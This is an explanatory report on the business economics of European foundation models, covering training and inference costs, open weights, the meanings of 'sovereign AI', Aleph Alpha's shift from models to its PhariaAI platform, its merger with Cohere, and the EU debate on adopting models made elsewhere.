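# European foundation models as an investment, and the move to enterprise AI platforms

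## What a foundation model is and what can be sold around it

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Most of those in commercial use are large language models (LLMs), which work mainly with text and code. They answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write software. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. Some European companies and governments have paid to develop their own, and others are considering it. Developers spend a large sum before a model has any users, so an investor needs to know who will pay that money back and for what. Jonas Andrulis, then head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said in September 2024 that a European language model alone was "not sufficient as a business model".

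Four companies come up repeatedly in this debate. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, sells software that helps companies and public authorities use AI models. Mistral, in Paris, develops models and sells access to them. Cohere, a Canadian company, builds models for businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. DeepL, in Cologne, sells machine translation.

### How developers make a model

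An LLM is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for using them to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a large body of text through the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that pretraining a top 2025 model takes 8 to 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining runs on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 3,800 of them.

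A pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Developers fix this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mistral, for example, gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after showing a preview in early October 2026, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training.

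Developers evaluate a model as they develop it, using standard tests, blind comparisons in which people rate answers without knowing which model wrote them, and red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave. Mistral brought in security companies and state authorities to red-team Large 4 before releasing its parameters.

Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. The chips do a new round of computation for every token the model writes. Large 4 uses only 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

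### Fixed cost and cost per request

Training is a fixed cost, so the developer pays the same whether ten people use the model or ten million. Inference adds a cost for each request. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that the computing to train a top 2025 model costs $20–100 million and that running it costs $1–2 per million tokens. Both figures are rough. The training figure excludes operating costs, which could add another 50–100%, and a design like Mistral's should cost less to run.

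An extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but according to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), AI inference, integration, maintenance and oversight cost money for as long as anyone uses the model.

A simple condition connects the two kinds of cost. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, a supplier trains a model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F

where p is the price per unit of usage, c the cost of serving that unit, U the usage expected over the model's life (with later usage discounted) and F the cost of training. Suppose training cost $50 million and each million tokens left 50 cents after the cost of serving them. The developer would then need to sell 100 trillion tokens to break even.

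It would also need to sell them fast. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and deprecated it eleven months later, on 31 October 2026, telling customers to build anything new on its successor, Large 4. A state that wants the model for reasons other than sales can have taxpayers cover a shortfall, but a company has to find the money from customers or from investors who expect customers later.

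### The layers of the business, and one ministry's bill

Customers buy from one or more of five layers: chips and data centres, models, platforms, applications, and consulting. They rarely buy a model alone. For example, a ministry with 2,000 officials and ten million pages of files, many of them scans, might want staff to be able to ask a question in plain German and get an answer that cites the right file. If each official asks twenty questions a day on 220 working days, that makes 8.8 million questions a year. The sums below use public list prices and guesses about usage, so only their rough proportions matter.

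**Chips and data centres.** Nvidia and a few others sell the chips. Cloud companies, the largest of which are called hyperscalers, rent them out by the hour, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a 2025 price of $2–3.50 per GPU-hour. The biggest buyers sign long contracts instead. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has agreed to seven worth $630 billion in total, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, so much of the money in this layer passes through to the chip makers. The ministry normally pays for chips only indirectly, through the price of the other products and services it buys.

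**Models.** Developers charge for access by the token, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model returns. For Large 4, Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens in and $2.10 per million out. If the ministry's software sends 5,000 tokens of file excerpts with each question and gets 500 back, a question costs just under half a cent, and a year of questions costs about $40,000. If the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, bringing its output to, say, 5,000 tokens, the bill roughly triples. Without that reasoning, the ministry uses 48 billion tokens a year, about one two-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the break-even example.

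A company can also sell tokens from a model it did not train. Mistral's *Pricing* lists GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, at about double the price of Mistral's own flagship.

**Platforms.** An enterprise platform is software that connects models to an organisation's data, controls who may use them and runs applications on them. Orchestration is the part that sends each task to the right model, data source or tool. The ministry needs a platform because no model comes with the contents of its files, and because officials should find only the files they have permission to read. On Mistral's price list, turning scanned pages into text for a searchable library costs $3 per 1,000 pages, and indexing costs $1 per million tokens. For ten million pages of about 500 tokens each, the ministry would pay $30,000 once for the conversion and $5,000 once for the indexing. After that, each search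 costs one cent, or $88,000 a year in total, which is about twice the cost of the model's short answers. Large organisations usually negotiate a price for the whole platform.

**Applications** are the programs the official opens, usually priced per user per month. Mistral's *Pricing* page for its assistant, Vibe, lists a team plan at $24.99. For 2,000 officials that is about $600,000 a year, fifteen times the lower token bill. This comparison somewhat overstates the application's commercial advantage, because the subscription has to cover its own inference and includes coding and much else besides file search, and a ministry would negotiate a lower price. DeepL's translation subscriptions also belong in this layer.

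**Consulting.** Consultants charge by the day or by the project to sort out the old filing system, settle the data protection questions, adapt the model and train the staff. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that tested Large 4, told Mistral that it could tailor the model to clients with strict rules on where data may go. Four consultants working for 110 days at an assumed $1,500 a day each would cost the ministry $660,000, more than the year's subscriptions.

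So the model may be a small part of the customer's bill even when nothing else would work without it. A larger share of the bill does not necessarily make the other layers better businesses, because consulting fees go largely to salaries.

### Open weights and the ministry's own machines

A ministry that doesn't want its files to leave the building can deploy a model on-premises, which means running it on computers the ministry owns or controls. Open-weight models, whose parameters (or "weights") anyone can download and run under a licence, can be deployed this way, but so can some closed ones. Mistral kept the weights of its Medium 3 closed and still let customers run the model on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*).

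Open-weight models can still come with conditions. Large 4 is open-weight, but *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its licence as free only until the user starts selling hosting of the model. The condition makes commercial sense because without it a cloud company could download the weights and undercut Mistral's token prices, having paid nothing for the training.

If the ministry runs the model in-house, it can use the open weights for its own purposes without buying tokens, so the developer earns nothing unless it sells support, a platform or some other service. The ministry does not necessarily save money. A compressed version of Large 4 takes up roughly 500 gigabytes, so this estimate assumes a server with eight GPUs. At 2025 rental prices, those cost between $140,000 and $245,000 a year, whether or not they are in use, against a token bill of $40,000. The ministry would have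 to ask at least three and a half times as many questions before the server cost less than buying tokens, assuming the server could handle that many. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) also finds that self-hosting is not automatically cheaper, and that the hardware has to be heavily used or the buyer has to want it for sovereignty or privacy.

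### Two figures that sellers quote

Annualised revenue, or "run rate", is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it can be far higher than actual revenue for the year. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, while Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts its booked revenue for the whole year at $4.6 billion. Both can be right, because the run rate is a projection that comes true only if customers keep buying at December's pace. "Annual recurring revenue" is narrower, counting only subscriptions and contracts.

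Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mostly inference and support staff. Training does not count as a direct cost, so a developer can report a healthy gross margin and still lose money on every model it makes. Companies do not always publish their gross margin, and similar measures can mislead. Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, which left 52% of revenue after computing costs. Lorica notes that those costs include training new models, so the ratio understates what Anthropic keeps from inference alone. The ratio also leaves out the cost of support staff.

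### Four meanings of "European"

A seller that calls a model European may mean that the company is European-owned, that the computers are in Europe, that European law applies, or that the model handles European languages well. A product can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A German ministry that rents an American company's servers in Frankfurt is using computers that are in Europe but under foreign ownership. The ministry may also face a legal problem, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data are stored abroad. If a French company runs a Chinese model in a French data centre, only the service is European. A model's good German doesn't show that Europeans control it, because American and Chinese developers can also train on German text.

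Ownership can also be mixed. Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to merge in September 2026. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere (2026) announced the result as the "First Transatlantic Sovereign AI Solution".

Strictly defined, sovereign AI is AI that a state or organisation can run and control without permission from a foreign supplier or government, though sellers use the term more loosely. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, written for buying cloud services for EU institutions, is much more exact. It separately scores ownership, exposure to foreign law, the place of processing and other factors such as the supply chain, but has no criterion for language. It then gives the service an overall level from 0 to 4, equal to its lowest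 level on any objective, so European ownership cannot make up for a foreign legal claim on the data. The Commission now wants a four-tier scheme for public-sector cloud and AI across the EU, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports. The law firm CMS objects in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* that ownership and jurisdiction are "blunt" ways to measure the risk.

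Mistral Large 4 does well on all four meanings. A French company trained it in its own European data centres, on text that included every official EU language, and offers a version that the company runs itself under European law. Customers can also get the model in other regions, where that last assurance may not hold. The data centres use Nvidia chips. The Commission concedes that its own top level, which allows no critical dependence on anyone outside the EU, is "not today relevant" while Europe depends on others for chips and hardware.

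## Aleph Alpha and the argument that a model is not a business

Jonas Andrulis spent five years trying to build a European model before deciding that it was not enough of a business. A former Apple manager, he founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 with co-founders including Samuel Weinbach. Bergen (2024) reports in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* that they pitched it as a cutting-edge developer committed to "European values" such as transparency and regulatory compliance. In April 2022 they released Luminous, a model that handled text and images in five languages.

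OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later, and German politicians and journalists began looking for a German answer to it. "That attention needed a target," Ludwig Ensthaler, Aleph Alpha's first investor, told Bergen. Andrulis was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz often. In November 2023 the economy minister, Robert Habeck, stood next to him to announce that Aleph Alpha had raised more than $500 million from backers including SAP and Bosch. The company then had about 60 employees. When the newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover and told all of Europe to hope for his success, Ensthaler wondered if it was a joke.

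Andrulis was selling independence at the time, and told Sifted, a news site about European startups, in February 2023 that many strong companies "don't want to be dependent on Microsoft or Google". But Luminous then received no notable updates while competitors released one model after another, and by the summer of 2024 German media were reporting that many users found it poor.

In late August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, which it called an "operating system for generative AI". The platform works with Aleph Alpha's own models or anyone else's. The government of Baden-Württemberg, the company's home state, had already arranged to use it. Part of the state's system ran on an Aleph Alpha model and another part on a Mistral model. About a week after the launch, Andrulis gave Bergen the interview in which he used the phrase "not sufficient as a business model".

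### What the $500 million consisted of

In an ordinary financing round investors pay cash for shares. Most of Aleph Alpha's round was something else, which the company confirmed only well after the announcement. Bergen gives the parts:

- €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. Its founder is the billionaire behind Schwarz Group, the retail conglomerate that owns the supermarket chain Lidl.
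- €110 million was equity, meaning money paid for shares.
- The rest, roughly €50 million at the exchange rate of the time, was revenue guarantees, in which investors promised to buy from the company.

The equity was the only part Aleph Alpha could spend as it liked. The grant works out at €30 million a year for research, and the company was to benefit from it only indirectly, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Aleph Alpha's alleged 500-million financing and the background*, a translated investigation by the business magazine *Capital*. The partners also planned to publish their joint results, so competitors could use them. A revenue guarantee is worth less than its face value because the company must spend money to deliver what the investor buys. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the total also included licences bought in advance and commitments to "business development".

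Capital obtained Aleph Alpha's unpublished 2023 annual report, which listed about €108 million in the company's bank account at the end of that year, and its investor presentation, which asked for only $100 million. So the company raised about what it had sought, and the damage came from the half-billion headline figure. Andrulis had insisted in early 2024 that all the money would arrive and that nobody had inflated the sum. The Financial Times had reported at the time of the announcement that only a quarter was equity, but people kept repeating the larger figure. Philipp Klöckner, a technology analyst, called it "a big PR stunt" that ended up showing that nobody could raise such sums in Germany.

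The company never disclosed a valuation. Andre Retterath, who chaired its board, told Bergen that the unusual structure made one hard to calculate. According to The Decoder, a source who had seen the terms told the blogger Thomas Knüwer that investors got about 20% of the shares for about $100 million, which would make the company worth $500–625 million. Mistral raised €385 million a month later and was valued at $6 billion by June 2024.

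### Sales before and after the change of strategy

Aleph Alpha sold very little while Luminous was its main product. Its 2023 revenue was under €1 million. Its target had been €5.5 million according to Sifted and Capital, or €5.9 million according to Bergen. The company lost €18.9 million that year. Andrulis later told the Sifted Summit, a startup conference, that he thought of 2023 as "almost pre-revenue" because he had spent it raising money and had no multi-year contracts.

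Documents seen by Bloomberg set targets of €20 million for 2024 and €70 million for 2025. Aleph Alpha reported what followed in its *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobby register.

| Year | Revenue target | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €5.5–5.9 million | under €1 million | €18.9 million |
| 2024 | €20 million | €31.0 million | €2.1 million |
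| 2025 | €70 million | €41.5 million | €34.1 million |

The company beat its 2024 target by half, then missed its 2025 target by €28 million even though revenue grew by a third. Costs grew much faster than revenue in 2025. Staff costs rose from €13 million to €32 million, and bought-in services cost another €16 million, or 39% of revenue. The 2024 loss was small partly because it included €9.5 million of "other operating income" and €3.8 million of interest. Without them, the company would have lost about €15 million in 2024 and €36 million in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had €67.8 million in the bank, down from €92.8 million a year earlier.

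According to people who spoke to Bergen, annual recurring revenue had already reached about €20 million by early September 2024, when PhariaAI had been on sale for about a week. That makes it hard to credit the platform for that year's jump, though it may still have helped, since some customers were using earlier versions of the same software. The investors' promises to buy may have helped too. Andrulis told the Sifted Summit that having Bosch, Schwarz Group and SAP as shareholders made it quicker to win business from them.

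The accounts give revenue as a single figure, without separating what shareholders paid from what customers with no stake in the company paid. Aleph Alpha's entry in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) declares no donations for 2025 and no public grants above €10,000. Subsidies are therefore an unlikely source of the 2025 revenue, though it could still include paid research for a shareholder or its foundation. At least some of the demand came from customers who were not investors. In July 2025, Aleph Alpha (2025) listed multi-year framework contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and with BWI, which runs IT for the German armed forces.

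### Andrulis's argument

Andrulis made his case to Bergen and then again at the Sifted Summit that autumn. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Keeping a model competitive costs more and more.
2. The big technology companies don't need to make money on models, because models strengthen the rest of their business.
3. Customers pay for systems that get a job done, and a model is only one part of such a system.
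4. So a company that has only a model to sell can't repay its investors.

On cost, Andrulis pointed to the dominance of a few rich companies and the spending race on computing that followed. "It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia," he told the summit, adding that the hard part was building a business that worked. In the condition for training a model, (p − c) × U ≥ F, the spending race raises F, the cost of training. It probably also lowers U, the model's lifetime usage, because customers leave an ageing model sooner when rivals spend heavily on newer ones.

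Andrulis's claim about the technology companies concerns p, the price. If Google or Microsoft can use a model to help sell something else, he argued, "they don't need to get a ROI on LLM investment", and a startup has to match prices that were never meant to cover costs. Neither Bergen nor Sifted reports any figures from him to support this. The claim fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they had no older business for their models to strengthen, although both relied on the technology giants for cash and computing.

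Andrulis was least explicit about what customers want. He talked about working alongside large companies to "transform their businesses", and about contracts worth millions over several years. The idea is plausible, since in the example of the ministry with ten million pages of files, the model's tokens cost far less than the applications or the consultants. But it doesn't follow that a platform company will do well. Microsoft and Google sell platforms too, and if they can afford to give away models, they can presumably afford to undercut PhariaAI. Andrulis seemed to half-concede this when he told Bergen, "Nobody knows how to build business models that make any sense", though he thought Aleph Alpha was a step ahead of the others.

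Andrulis's conclusion is narrower than it sounds when quoted. He said that "just" having a European model was not sufficient, which leaves room for a company that sells a model along with something else. He gave up hope that customers would pay enough for European independence to cover the cost of a leading model, but Aleph Alpha still marketed PhariaAI on sovereignty.

Andrulis also had an interest in making this argument, because he was selling a new platform and had to explain a bad year. He was pessimistic about Mistral too, and warned that its funding terms could cause it trouble later.

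### How much was the company's own fault

Several people close to Aleph Alpha gave Bergen another explanation, that the company was slow. Around the time of the 2023 round, its leaders were debating whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad and take money from the chip maker Intel. Some of these people said investors discussed replacing Andrulis before deciding to hire a chief operating officer, though Retterath denied that the directors had considered replacing him. German media reported product delays, customer complaints and departures of senior staff. Andrulis agreed that the company should be moving faster, but said any founder would think so.

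The company also chose to focus on Germany. It turned down Intel's offer and concentrated on domestic investors. Andrulis said he had wanted a deal that did not oblige the company to buy computing from its investors. Two former insiders said he kept the sales effort on German companies and agencies when others wanted to go abroad. In September 2024 the company had 30 to 40 customers, and 90–95% of its business was in Germany. Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months at the company as a vice president, thought German businesses were too averse to risk and too slow to decide.

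Slow customers seem to have held Aleph Alpha back, and the size of the German market probably did not. The research firm IDC expected German-speaking countries to spend $330 billion on computing and software by 2026, which is less than a third of the European total but thousands of times Aleph Alpha's revenue. Ensthaler saw the home market as an advantage, because German companies have particular privacy and regulatory needs that Aleph Alpha was well placed to meet.

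Both explanations could be true. A slow company suffers more when competing is expensive, and a company with little money has good reason to focus on its home market. This makes Aleph Alpha weak evidence for Andrulis's general claim. Testing whether a good European model can pay for itself requires selling one, and by 2023 Luminous was apparently not a good model. Aleph Alpha also had only about €110 million of equity. Computing for one top 2025 model costs an estimated $20–100 million, so that equity would pay for a few training runs at most, with nothing left for salaries.

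Mistral, which is also European, faced the same technology giants. In September 2026 it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, as Soltys reports. Investors were still willing to fund a European developer, so at least one European startup could still compete in 2024. But the valuation reflects expected profit, and Mistral's investors could still lose their money, as Andrulis suspected they might.

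Aleph Alpha's results after it changed strategy don't settle the argument either. In 2025, when it no longer depended on the model business, it missed its target and lost €34 million. This suggests that the model business was not its only problem. It may have carried its old faults into the new business.

### Aleph Alpha did not stop making models

Aleph Alpha released two new models together with PhariaAI, and Bergen reported that it planned to go on developing them. But it had stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta, and models were no longer the main part of what it sold. Many accounts wrongly say that it stopped building its own models. Sifted wrote that it had "pivoted from training its own large language models", and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, described a pivot "away from creating their own models".

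The new models, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control and Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned, have seven billion parameters each, less than a hundredth of the number in Mistral Large 4. Models this small can run on a single GPU, which suits customers who want to keep them on their own machines. Aleph Alpha said at launch that it had trained both from scratch on seven languages, focusing on English, German, French and Spanish, and that they gave concise answers. The "control" version adapts to users' preferences, and the "aligned" version adds safety guardrails. The company rated both as level with the latest open models of similar size and said their training complied with European copyright and data protection law.

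Aleph Alpha published Pharia's weights and complete training code, but only for non-commercial research and education. Dingemanse's index ranks Pharia in the middle, as an open-weight model rather than a fully open one. Dingemanse also wonders whether Luminous was ever a working model of Aleph Alpha's own, or perhaps another provider's model under a new name. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of missing demonstrations and documentation, which companies often take down after retiring a product. Customers did complain about the quality of Luminous, so they were evidently able to use it.

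In January 2025 Aleph Alpha announced T-Free, a "tokenizer-free" model design, and a collaboration on it with the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, Schwarz Group's technology arm. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, normally using a list of word pieces that the developer fixes before training. If most of the text used to build that list was English, a long German compound such as *Grundstücksverkehrsgenehmigung* may be split into many small fragments. The model then needs more computation to read the word and may learn it less well. A customer who later adapts the model to a specialised field has the same problem with technical vocabulary, because the list is already fixed. Aleph Alpha said that removing the tokenizer made it more efficient to adapt a model to other languages, alphabets and industries. That would be an advantage for a company with German ministries and manufacturers as customers,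 whether or not its models could match the best American ones.

Aleph Alpha continued its research after that. In 2025 it released a software library that can double the speed of language models, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). It has since published a method for reducing false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, as the ministry's file search would have to do. *Aleph Alpha* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company released another language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry.

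This fits Andrulis's argument better than the idea that Aleph Alpha was leaving the field. If a model can't repay its cost alone, a company can still train small ones to improve its other products. Aleph Alpha was doing on a small scale what Andrulis said the technology giants do. The foundation's grant, which does not have to earn a return, helps make that affordable.

### The founder's departure and the merger with Cohere

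Aleph Alpha still attracted new investors after it changed strategy. Deutsche Bank bought a stake that November and praised the company's "sovereign and explainable" AI as a good fit for a heavily regulated industry (Deutsche Bank, 2024). By July 2025 Aleph Alpha had more than 300 employees. That month it appointed Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, as co-chief executive alongside Andrulis, and hired Ilhan Scheer from the consultancy Accenture to lead growth.

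Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. The company said he would chair its advisory board, but its press release didn't quote him, and Handelsblatt took the omission as a sign that others had pushed him aside. According to heise's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*, Spörri was still drawing pay from Schwarz Group on top of his new salary. Schwarz had its own use for Aleph Alpha because Schwarz Digits runs a cloud service, STACKIT, and wants to compete with Amazon and Microsoft. Scheer became joint chief executive in January 2026.

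Andrulis apparently never took up the advisory post. "I'm out," he told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in early 2026, although he was still the largest shareholder, with 28%. Around the same time, Schwarz Group, which already held 14%, agreed to buy Bosch's stake of about 6%, as heise's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* reports, and the new managers planned to cut about 50 jobs. Andrulis later announced a new AI startup with the consultancy Roland Berger.

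On 24 April 2026 Aleph Alpha and Cohere announced plans to merge. In Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), Schwarz Group committed €500 million to Cohere's next financing round, and the partners said the merged company would offer its products on STACKIT. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, announced on 16 September that the two sides had signed the deal. The merged company will have more than 1,000 employees, with Scheer as chief operating officer and Weinbach as chief research officer, and the Heidelberg office will become a research centre. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source familiar with it told the Canadian news site BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha.

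The Financial Times reported a value of about $20 billion for the combined company. That is about 70 times what the two companies took in during 2025, based on Aleph Alpha's accounts and Deutscher's revenue figure for Cohere. Investors had valued Cohere alone at $7 billion a year earlier, and it presumably accounts for most of the $20 billion. Clauday's *Cohere Buys Aleph Alpha to Build a $20B Sovereign-AI Powerhouse* says that Cohere's shareholders will own about 90% and Aleph Alpha's 10%. This split may be unreliable, because Clauday is a news aggregator and the same article values Aleph Alpha at €2.7 billion in 2023, several times what the leaked terms implied. CNBC reported that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine of theirs, but that ratio doesn't give the ownership split without the number of shares in each company.

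If the 10% stake and the $20 billion valuation are both right, Aleph Alpha's owners will get shares worth $2 billion. Handelsblatt had put the whole company at around half a billion euros in October 2025, and a heavy loss was later reported for that year. Cohere may be paying for things that don't appear in the accounts. *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, published by The Decoder, quotes a person familiar with the plans who called Aleph Alpha's contracts with the federal digital ministry and Baden-Württemberg a major draw. The German government also intends to be an anchor customer and to give sovereign AI priority when it buys. Aleph Alpha's most valuable asset may therefore have been its access to German public buyers, which is roughly what one would expect from Andrulis's argument.

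The new owners have not given up on large models, however. The April announcement promised to speed up work on "next-generation frontier models", and when someone asked Weinbach on stage in September if the merged company could rival OpenAI and Anthropic, he said yes. Aleph Alpha's researchers are therefore going back to competing to build large models, which the company had stopped doing under Andrulis, but now as part of a larger company that sells both models and workplace software.

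Who controls the merged company matters a lot to German customers who bought from Aleph Alpha because it was German. Cohere promised to invest in both home countries and to provide "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Those safeguards could be strong or weak, depending, for example, on whether anyone in Germany could block a later sale to an American buyer. When the companies signed the deal, they still needed regulatory approval and expected to close before the end of 2026. They do not appear to have closed it by early December.

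## The case for using models made elsewhere

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable in the world at a given date. Her view of the whole continent was similar to the one Jonas Andrulis had reached two years earlier, when he gave up on selling a European model by itself. The Commission promised new initiatives in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, which its own summary, *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026), describes as sectors where industrial AI has potential "and we have the data".

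A year earlier von der Leyen had told the same parliament that "European AI is crucial for our independence", and heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported that the Commission wanted to promote European base models. Her position has changed less than the new sentence suggests. Nieuws.nl's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that in the 2026 speech she also said Europe must do its best to stay in the AI race and not fall behind the United States and China. The Commission had launched a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres that July.

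Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers, told Politico in October that trying to build a competitive frontier lab now seemed very unrealistic. He wanted governments and companies to work out how to create value with the technology instead of struggling to catch up. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported his remarks in *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), its account of the Politico article. Junestrand has an interest here, since a company that sells applications benefits when models are plentiful and cheap. Arthur Mensch also has an interest, since his company, Mistral, sells models. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the idea "a fundamental mistake".

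Some economists with no product to sell reach the same conclusion. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues in *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) that Europe can gain more by adopting AI than by developing it. Luis Garicano, a Spanish economist and former member of the European Parliament, wants Europe to be a smart second mover. According to *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026), he thinks Europe should accept that it won't compete at the frontier and concentrate on spreading AI through the economy. On this view, Europe would be more sovereign if it adopted AI quickly than if it built models but was slow to use them.

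The strongest case for using models made elsewhere rests on four claims. Followers soon get what the leaders have, so being late does little harm. Most of the economic gain from a technology goes to the people who use it, so Europe can benefit without making it. Europe can also bring its own industrial data and customers to the technology. And since money is limited, Europe should spend it on adoption, which returns more per euro than trying to catch up would.

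### How quickly followers catch up

Bruegel gives two reasons to think that a lead at the frontier is temporary. Computing is becoming exponentially more efficient, so a follower can reach a given level of capability for much less than the leader paid. Leaders also can't stop others from copying them. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly did this with OpenAI's technology before its success in early 2025. Bruegel concludes that it makes little sense to obsess over a race that nobody can dominate for long.

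Mistral's price list offers some support for using models made elsewhere, because it includes a Chinese model alongside Mistral's own. A European customer can already choose between models from three continents and switch when a better one appears.

But one case from early 2025 doesn't show how long a follower has to wait, and how much it loses by waiting depends on the task. A ministry that wants to search its files loses almost nothing by using last year's model, but a bank that wants to find security flaws in its software before an attacker does could lose a lot. Models may also spread faster than the skill to make them. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. She agreed that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models, but thought it needed "enough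 technical depth in models and hardware" to keep any advantage in applying them.

Fast convergence is also a flawed argument against building, because if copying is cheap, a European developer can copy too and stay near the frontier for a fraction of what the leaders spend. Bruegel's evidence better supports Andrulis's narrower claim that such a developer would struggle to make a profit because others would copy its model as well.

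### Who gains from a general technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most industries can use it and build on it. Bruegel compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, where regulators guaranteed access to the networks and other industries thrived as a result. The comparison is suggestive, but Bruegel does not quantify it.

The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of new technology as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and consumers got nearly all the rest. This is an average over many industries, and some innovators kept far more. It also covers a single country, so it is a weaker guide to how gains divide between a country that makes a technology and one that imports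 it.

If AI follows the same pattern, von der Leyen and Andrulis are right for the same reason. Competition between developers would pass the gains to users, which would benefit Europe as a user of AI but hurt anyone who has paid to train a model. But the pattern depends on that competition. If only two or three companies supplied the best models, prices could stay high and those companies could keep much more than 2%. Jarek Kutylowski, DeepL's chief executive, already sees money moving to model makers in software engineering, where companies now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries.

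Users also have to turn the technology into something valuable. Bruegel concedes that this has been hard, and describes the step from adoption to productivity gains as a puzzle that the United States has not solved. Bruegel presents this as an opening for Europe, but it could equally mean that the gains are smaller or slower than people hope, in which case Europe would not necessarily do better.

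European companies have plenty of room to adopt more AI. In its survey for 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Denmark had the highest share, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at about 5%. The survey counts a company that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has reorganised around it, so it is a better measure of how many companies use AI than of how extensively they use it.

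These figures support the case for adoption. Denmark has no frontier developer, so a country evidently doesn't need one to lead in using AI. Four in five companies were not using AI although any of them could buy American models, which suggests that a shortage of models did not hold them back. More likely obstacles are a lack of skills, disorganised data or no obvious use for AI. Public money can fix some of these more easily than others.

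### Factories, hospitals and their data

Von der Leyen has said several times that Europe's advantage lies in its industry. On her way into an EU summit in Dublin on 13 November, she said that Europe could benefit greatly from using data from its strong manufacturing sector (B.T., *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem*, 2026). On 30 November, she said that engineering know-how and industrial data could let Europe lead the world in industrial AI (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*).

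Bruegel suggests adapting general models with small, specific datasets for the businesses that own the data. The idea is that general models learn mostly from text that anyone can collect, while a machine-tool maker's records of which parts failed, and after what vibrations, sit on the company's own computers. Bruegel gives no example of a company that has done this profitably. An American supplier could adapt the model just as well if the manufacturer hired it, so the advantage belongs to the manufacturer and not to European AI companies in general. That matters a good deal to an investor in European AI, though it is no objection if the aim is to make the manufacturer more productive.

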